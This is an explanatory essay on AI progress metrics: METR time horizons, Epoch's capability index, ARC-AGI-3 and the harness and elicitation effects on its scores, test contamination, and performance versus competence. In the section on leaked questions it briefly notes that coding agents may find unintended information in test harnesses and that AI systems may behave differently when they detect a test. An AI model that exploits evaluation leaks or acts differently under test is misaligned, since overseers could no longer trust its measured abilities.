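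METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the system's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A higher α means a stronger system, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

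Whether GPT-5 could do "two-hour tasks" or "half-hour tasks" in 2025 depended on how often it had to succeed. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. The curve gives it a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

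The best-known finding is that time horizons grow exponentially. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current suite, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours from there takes about five doublings, or 2.7 years at the 196-day rate and 1.2 years at the 89-day rate.

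Part of the difference comes from the tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the older suite of 170 tasks and 131 days with the newer one, for which METR added harder tasks and fixed or removed faulty ones. These changes cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, even though GPT-5 itself had not changed.

Doubling the time a task takes people also doesn't always increase its difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise steadily with length beyond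 the range METR has tested. If difficulty levels off again among tasks that take weeks, horizons could rise quickly with little change in ability, and if it rises steeply, they could stall.

### Where the long tasks run out

The data are sparsest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the latest models. METR had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) criticizes the suite for having only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where most of that year's frontier progress took place.

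*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how far uncertainty about the human times could distort the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. So METR's chart is better evidence about the speed of progress than about how much AI can do today.

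By early 2026 the suite was close to saturation. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra noted that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four reliably. When so few tasks are still too hard for a model, small choices in the analysis start to affect its estimated horizon. In March METR reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

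In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, it ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success to pursue.

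In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. This all-or-nothing score doesn't show whether the designs were nearly good enough or worthless.

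### Merging many benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, takes a different approach. It combines scores from many benchmarks instead of relying on a single suite. Ho, Denain and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model gets one number for its ability, C, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty, D, and another for how sharply it separates models, s. The expected score is

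1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The scale can compare two models even if they took different benchmarks, just as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other. For the same reason, the scale still works after a benchmark saturates, because a harder one can replace it.

Suppose two models have ECI scores of 150 and 160, and both take three invented benchmarks with s = 0.1. They score 95% and 98% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 120, 50% and 73% on one with a difficulty of 150, and 2% and 5% on a hard one with a difficulty of 190. The same ten-point difference in ECI produces a gap of 3 percentage points on the easy and hard benchmarks and 23 on the middle one.

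A point on Epoch's index has meaning only within that index. Epoch set the scale by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions also determine the size of the intervals.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. But when Lee calculated separate indices in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A single number works best when models that do well on one test also do well on the others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one common factor explained 92% of the variation across four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models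 released from September 2024 on. The later group had four models, so the fall may be partly chance, though it fits the uneven profile of current systems.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, notes that growth on the ECI became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, around when METR's horizons also began to grow faster. This agreement between the two scales makes it less likely that the speed-up is just a product of METR's choice of tasks, although AI companies' heavy investment in coding could have affected both.

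### Why neither scale has a line for advanced AI

Neither scale includes a score that marks the arrival of AGI. The ECI has no human reference point. Time horizons use human time as their unit, but nobody has shown that a horizon of a month, a year or a decade would amount to AGI. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that most jobs don't require much planning beyond a month, so an AI that could do anything a person can do remotely in a month could automate much of the economy. But METR tests mainly technical tasks, so a one-month horizon on its tests wouldn't show that an AI could do all of that work.

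METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

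The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks this makes a large practical difference. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used ECI scores to extrapolate METR's chart and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of September 2026. That was 133 times the horizon OpenAI had estimated from its own internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because they depend on converting one scale into another beyond the range METR had measured. But the conversion alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large. On a smaller scale, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

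*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking particular milestones and comparing the work of older and newer models side by side, instead of looking for a single number. These methods don't produce a neat trend line, but a milestone such as "designs an evaluation that METR's staff would use" is clear without a unit of measurement.

### Novices, typical adults and experts

In the railway example, the gap grew when the AI was compared with dispatchers instead of ordinary adults. How much it grows also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a system gets 95% of steps right in the 20-step task, while novices get 90%, the median adult 95% and experts 99%.

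| Human baseline | Tasks people finish | System's lead per step | System's lead on finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 12% | 5 points | 24 points |
| Median adult | 36% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Expert | 82% | −4 points | −46 points |

If we score steps, the system is slightly further ahead of the novices than it is behind the experts, but if we score finished tasks, it is almost twice as far behind the experts as it is ahead of the novices. Some benchmarks include a comparison with humans in the score. ARC-AGI-3, for example, compares how many actions a system and a person need to solve a puzzle.

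GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is a real example. When David Rein and colleagues introduced it in 2023, experts in a question's own field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with web access and an average of over half an hour per question. GPT-4 scored 39%, which was 5 points above the non-experts and 26 below the experts. A median adult would presumably have scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

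But no single person is an expert in all three subjects. If each subject made up a third of the test, a physicist would score about 65% on the physics questions and 34% on the rest, or 44% overall. GPT-4 scored only 5 points lower. An expert baseline that covers many fields measures the combined ability of a group of specialists, so an AI could outperform every individual and still fall short of it.

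A time horizon depends on whose working speed is used to measure the tasks. METR's two-hour tasks are ones that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not someone who already knows the project. If someone familiar with the project could do them in 30 minutes, a system with a two-hour horizon by METR's measure would have a 30-minute horizon by the insider's. That is a difference of two doublings, or about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 196 days and 6 months at 89 days. The doubling time itself would stay the same as long as insiders were four times faster on tasks of every length. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR's more skilled testers may have tended to get the harder tasks, which can't be checked with the public data. If they did, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the measured doubling time would be wrong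 as well.

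## The same model under different test conditions

How a tester runs a benchmark can change the size of the gap as much as the scoring rule does. To measure this effect, a tester can keep the model and the tasks the same and change the model's tools, its computing time or how much of its earlier work it can see. If the score jumps, it is often hard to tell whether the model could already do more than the first test showed or the new setup supplied part of the solution.

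The best recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. In just over five months, the headline gap between leading AI systems and people shrank from almost 100 points to almost zero. Part of the drop came from better models and part from a different harness, the software that shows the game to the model and stores the model's notes.

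### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would be of little help. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept the other 110 private. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, which it calls the semi-private set.

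A system's score on each level it finishes is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)².

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores (10 ÷ 20)², or 25%. At 100 actions the formula gives 1%, but in practice the AI would get nothing, because the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. Only actions count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

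Squaring makes the overall score hard to interpret. A system would score 25% if it finished every level in twice the human number of moves, or if it matched people on a quarter of the games and scored zero on the rest.

### What "humans score 100%" meant

ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The AI score was for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

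The human score of 100% means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. The foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions, and paid them a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

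ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports how human testers did on the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. Across all the games, testers succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on these games. Human scores were higher on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark in the series. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tried its private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

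The human baseline also changed soon after launch. It was originally the second-best of the ten players, and no level could earn more than 100%. The foundation found that one lucky run could set an unfair standard, so it switched to the median player on each level and raised the cap to 115%. The median includes only people who finished the level, so it is still a higher standard than the average tester. The change made little difference to models that could hardly finish a level. In the revised launch table, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%, up from 0.25%, and GPT-5.4 has 0.20%. The change matters more for later claims that AI has beaten the human baseline, because the original one was harder to beat.

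### One model, two harnesses

In early July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set the record on the semi-private games with a score of only 7.8%. Anthropic's Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2% later that month. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize credited the improvement to stronger logical reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. It passes the model's visible replies forward, so the model can leave notes for itself, but it discards the model's hidden reasoning after each move. When the history gets too long, it also drops the oldest turns. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning and summarizes old turns instead of dropping them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

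| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

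Reasoning effort seems to matter enormously with the Standard harness, where the best and worst settings are 45 points apart, but it hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. Someone who had seen only the Standard harness results would probably have recommended more thinking time, when the model mainly needed a better record of what it had already worked out. The lowest effort with the Provider Adapter scored 34 points higher than the highest effort with the Standard harness, and cost less.

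The choice of harness affects comparisons between models too. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this comparison itself. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large difference.

Even the ranking of models can depend on the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the Standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't label the harness, shows GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.7%.

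### What the model lost between moves

OpenAI had reported the same problem about five weeks before Astra's release. Its researchers wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was so bad at simple puzzle games. They found that the model had to work out the game afresh at every move, because it could see its earlier moves but not its reasoning for them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing old turns raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote only a sixth as much text. The gap between the model's score and OpenAI's estimate for the average tester shrank from 35 points to 10 with no change to the model. OpenAI benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra showed a similar effect.

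In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate the causes by changing one part of the harness at a time. On four games, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 63 points lower with the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter. Summarizing old turns while still inviting the model to take notes recovered 86% of the difference without restoring any hidden reasoning, compared with 43% when the invitation was removed. These figures are rough because each setup was run only once per game, but they suggest that a decent summary can make up for much of the missing reasoning. Astra's results seem to fit, since it still scored 61 points higher with the Provider Adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none", which should have left little hidden reasoning to keep.

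In a second experiment, Lencevicius gave models invented tasks that required a fact from many steps earlier, which the harness had already dropped. When the small OpenAI model gpt-6-luna could look the fact up again, it succeeded in all 200 episodes. When it couldn't, it succeeded in 15, about as many as expected from guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5 had 200 successes when it could look the fact up and none when it couldn't.

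This helps explain why a harness can ruin one test and barely affect another. An exam question usually contains everything the model needs. In a game with hidden rules, the most important information is what the player has concluded so far, and the screen doesn't show that.

The foundation defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. Chollet, one of its founders, also argues that ordinary people manage without special help. But every human tester kept their memories from one move to the next, which a model can't fully do when the harness discards its reasoning. The Standard harness still seems useful for comparing models, especially in how well they take notes. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to what AI can do in ordinary use, because OpenAI's own products also keep reasoning and summarize long conversations. ARC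 Prize now publishes both scores.

### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The designers had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even after it learned to finish the games. They thought a person would understand a new game after a little exploration, while an AI would have to try far more things. ARC Prize now describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern in leading models, where a model that has worked out the rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

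Astra's notes partly show how it managed this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it would make next. When ARC Prize let it run code in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, it wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols' movements. The human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG runs as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

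People were still much cheaper. The best Astra run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Measuring the gap in dollars would therefore have put people ahead by a factor of about 27 on the same day that the AI was ahead in moves.

OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra an AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings and share one narrow format, whereas the real world is open-ended. ARC Prize had also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived. Other tests support this caution. TNW reports that Astra scored the same as its predecessor on the broad Intelligence Index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, doing better on some kinds of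 work and worse on others.

When the foundation published the human results, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The foundation can consistently hold that failing the games rules out AGI while passing them doesn't establish it, just as failing an eye test can rule someone out as a pilot. But the failure has to come from the model and not from the test conditions. Two memory settings can triple a model's score, so a low score is much weaker evidence against AGI than the foundation's statement implies.

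### Tools, computing time and further training

Harnesses are only one part of what researchers call elicitation, the effort to get a system's best performance. Tom Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to measure its effects in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). They estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same gains as better prompts, tools and similar methods. Matching most of the methods would have taken more than a fivefold increase in training computation. The models in that survey are long out of date, but recent experiments have found larger effects than many people would have guessed.

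GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example, because several groups tested it on the same 25 public games.

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's Standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness, with reasoning kept and old turns summarized | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's harness, in which the model acts by writing code | 85.1% |
| Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program | 95.4% |

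Furgale, Klingler and colleagues (2026) got the third result, in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, by giving a single agent a page of instructions and letting it work with live Python objects instead of long passages of text. Zeng, Wang and colleagues got the fourth, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, with a harness that has the model write a program to predict what each move will do, compare the predictions with what happens, and use the corrected program to plan. Neither group changed the model itself, so the same model went from far below the average tester on these games to far above.

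Extra computing time can also raise scores, though ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that they typically level off as thinking time increases. On ARC-AGI-2, an older set of grid puzzles, the best verified commercial model in December 2025 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. ARC Prize reported that a system from the company Poetiq, which repeatedly refined its answers, scored 54% at $30 per task. The two systems used different underlying models, so refinement may not explain the whole difference.

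Further training makes it harder to say what a model "can" do. In 2024, contestants got 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks with test-time training, which adjusts a model on the examples in each new puzzle before it answers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a more recent competition entry that ran a compressed open model offline on a single graphics card for nine hours. It reached 75.6% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. General-purpose models that ARC Prize tested in October, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored under 6%. The entry's strength came from a combination of many design choices, and one of the selected versions also had extra training.

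If a little training raises a model's score from 5% to 75%, the training may have revealed an existing ability or created a new one. The difference may hardly matter for judging how dangerous a model could become, since anyone with the model's weights and a modest budget could do the same training. It matters more for judging how general the model is, because a model that needs extra training for every new task doesn't handle new tasks very well.

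More elaborate setups don't always help. Lencevicius cites a contestant who added one layer at a time to a popular ARC-AGI-3 harness and found that almost none of the additions improved on the original. A poor result with a single harness is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached its limit.

### Leaked questions and tuning to the test

Test conditions can also make a model look better than it is. For example, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves that people made. Judged by its score alone, it would appear to have human-level ability, but it would be useless on any other game.

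Real harnesses can have a milder form of the same problem. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats this as evidence that part of the skill was in the harness and did not carry over. The first result shows that the model could play at least one game well, but 97.1% does not measure its ability at unfamiliar games in general.

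Choosing the best of several runs inflates scores too. Zeng and colleagues reran any game on which their system scored below 80, with a more powerful setting or model, and kept the higher result. They disclosed this, and some of the improvement surely came from the stronger setup. But rerunning an unchanged system under the same rule would also raise its score. If it solved each game half the time at random, keeping the better of two attempts would raise its success rate from 50% to 75%.

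The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when companies rerun tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. According to TNW, OpenAI changed five published figures after Astra's launch, including some for competitors' models. Not every change favoured Astra. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely change in the hours before a launch, and he suggested that companies explain any change to a published score.

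Leaked test material is harder to detect. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 encode colours as numbers, and when the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it did not tell the model which number stood for which colour. The model still used the correct colours in its reasoning, calling 3 green and 6 magenta. The foundation concluded that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. This doesn't mean that the model had memorized the private answers. A developer could have generated millions of similar puzzles and trained the model on the solutions, leaving very little in the private test that was new to it. The ARC material could also have entered the training data by accident, since these puzzles are all over the internet.

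Faisal reports that a specialized model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The best commercial model had scored close to that a year earlier, 37.6%, though on a different selection of tasks. Nobody would expect the small model to write a legal brief or repair a program. Two systems can therefore trail humans by nearly the same amount on a benchmark while one is much further from general ability than the other.

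Another risk is that agents that can run code may find information the testers never meant to provide. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) audited a coding agent for such leaks, found that earlier versions of the harness were vulnerable, and closed the leaks. AI systems may also behave differently when they detect that they are taking a test.

Private games protect against some of these errors. Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private set, so a recording of human moves on the public games can't explain the result. The foundation also deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. Private games offer less protection against a developer who trains a model on thousands of invented games in the same format, and outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI did this. If it did, Astra's score would still be an achievement, but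 it would be weaker evidence of how Astra would handle a kind of problem it had never practised.

### Why a changed score doesn't give a date

Comparing one model under two sets of conditions measures the size of an effect at a single moment. It doesn't give a rate of progress, and without a rate nobody can convert points into years. It can still expose errors in estimates that mix the two.

Suppose a forecaster in July 2026 had applied the steady-rate assumption to ARC-AGI-3. The best score on the semi-private games had risen from 0.5% at launch to 7.8% on 9 July, or about 2.1 points a month. At that rate, the best score at the start of September would have been about 12%, and the remaining 92 points would have taken another 44 months. Astra instead scored 62.7% with the same harness. Switching the same model to the Provider Adapter added 37 points, the equivalent of nearly 18 months of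 progress at the July rate.

The forecaster would have expected too long a wait, but the fast result is no better a basis for predicting when AGI will arrive. It shows that leading models got past one set of obstacles in months, but not how many others remain. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If the first scores are low, the headline gap will be wide again, even though the models will be no less capable than before.

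## Performance and understanding as indicators

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended so heavily on the test conditions that a steadier indicator would be useful. Many people think that indicator is understanding. In their view, a system that scores well without understanding what it is doing is further from AGI than its score suggests, and one that understands a lot but struggles with the test's format is closer than its score suggests.

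"Understanding" can refer to the machine or to the researchers who build it. A machine's understanding is its grasp of how something works, in a form that carries over to new cases. Researchers' understanding is how well they know what produces intelligence and what their machines still lack. Either can exist without the other. Engineers know exactly how a pocket calculator works, though few people would say that the calculator understands arithmetic. They might also build a machine that understands physics without being able to explain how it does so.

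### A table of measurements and a formula

*Machine understanding* (Huili Chen, Stephen Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of past measurements. EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the measurements reflect air resistance and the formula ignores it. But if the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, whereas EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 31 metres.

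If people score 90% on the same test, LOOK-UP has a gap of 7 points and EQUATION has a gap of 14. Yet LOOK-UP can improve only by adding one measurement at a time, while a single correction for air resistance would improve EQUATION's answers to every question. Someone who judged by the gap would wrongly conclude that LOOK-UP was closer to mastering the subject.

Whether EQUATION really understands falling objects depends on what understanding is. Huili Chen and colleagues distinguish model-based accounts, on which understanding is having the right internal structure, from ability-based accounts, on which it is being able to do the right things. Some philosophers add that a system needs the right history or conscious experience. Those requirements matter for whether a chatbot can understand grief, but they seem less important for predicting AGI, which is usually defined by the work a system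 can do. A forecaster mainly wants to know how a system will handle untested cases, and its internal structure is evidence of that.

### Brooks on performance and competence

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), Brooks warns that people who hear about a machine's performance on a task credit it with the competence of a human who performs equally well. When a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we assume they can also tell us how to pay for the bus. A person who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also tell us roughly how far a person can throw a Frisbee and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the same caption but could not answer either question.

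Brooks had used chess to make the same argument in 2015. Dozens of programs that ran on a laptop had higher rankings than any human ever had. But they could not explain why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with fewer good options, and they could teach a person only by serving as a sparring partner. Brooks concluded that better performance of this kind brought machines no closer to human competence at chess.

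These examples are out of date. Current chatbots can easily answer the Frisbee questions, and Huili Chen and colleagues cite research that extracted hidden chess knowledge from Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero to learn more about winning strategies. But the inference Brooks mainly warned about is still unreliable. According to *The Myth Buster*, his company Robust.AI's online summary of a Newsweek interview, Brooks now applies the warning to language models, whose fluency tempts people to believe the models have magical capabilities.

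Melanie Mitchell gives more recent evidence in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 190. In 2025, every model the researchers tested did substantially worse with the added details than on the original problems. A child who could solve the original problem might also be distracted, so a human control group would make the comparison stronger. But a high score on the original problems did not show that a model could ignore an irrelevant detail.

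Brooks's warning weakens the argument that AGI must be near because AI systems score well, but it does not show that AGI is far off. If performance is a poor guide to competence, a high score leaves us unsure how competent the system is, and the system could be more competent than Brooks expects.

### Failures that hide an ability

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies the same distinction to failures. He borrows it from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know from what they happen to say. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, babies seem to drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests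 that they expect unsupported things to fall.

Sometimes a subject still fails when the test is made fairer. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore brought up a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because Nim failed even with the most obvious obstacle removed, the researchers had much better grounds for thinking that chimpanzees lack the ability.

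Firestone recommends doing the same for machines and describes three ways to make a comparison fairer. One is to give the machine human limitations. For example, engineers can alter a photo of a cat so slightly that people see no change but an image-recognition network labels it a dog. When researchers first passed the images through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool the networks became visibly doglike, and people who saw the altered cat briefly also took it for a dog. The networks' original errors therefore don't prove that they see nothing as we do.

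Another way to compare people and machines fairly is to give people the machine's limitations. Some networks confidently label patterns of visual noise as a crossword puzzle or an armadillo. People wouldn't normally describe the patterns that way, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar choice, people chose the network's label more often than chance would predict.

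The remaining method is to adapt the task separately to humans and machines. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photo, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Image networks' accuracy fell gradually on the same patches, which suggested that they recognised objects in a fundamentally different way. But the researchers had chosen those patches by testing people. When other researchers chose patches by testing the networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

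These were image networks from before 2020, but the problem also affects language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's incidental demands can mask what a model can do. The effect of memory settings on ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent example.

Firestone's argument could be used to excuse any failure, because a defender can always blame the test. He avoids this by giving an example of a failure that he thinks is genuine. Nine image networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but all of them performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People find that task trivial, so human limitations can't explain the difference. The researchers attributed the networks' failure to a "fundamental inability" of feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output.

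Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) soon weakened even this conclusion by showing, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, that visual reasoning may not require feedback. The nine networks did fail, but their failure was weak evidence about what other networks of the same kind could learn. Someone who had counted feedback as a missing discovery and added years to a forecast for it might have added them unnecessarily.

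The human standard used in a comparison can also be unfair. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Firestone illustrates the problem with one popular scheme that ranks AI systems by how closely their behaviour and internal activity match human data. A small child would almost certainly score low on behaviour, despite having a human brain.

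### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can use the concepts they define. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand ideas in a fairly small number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can catch most misunderstandings. For example, someone who wrongly thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If models misunderstand ideas in other ways, they could pass the same exam without understanding the concept.

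The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples of it, write new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce the rhymes, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

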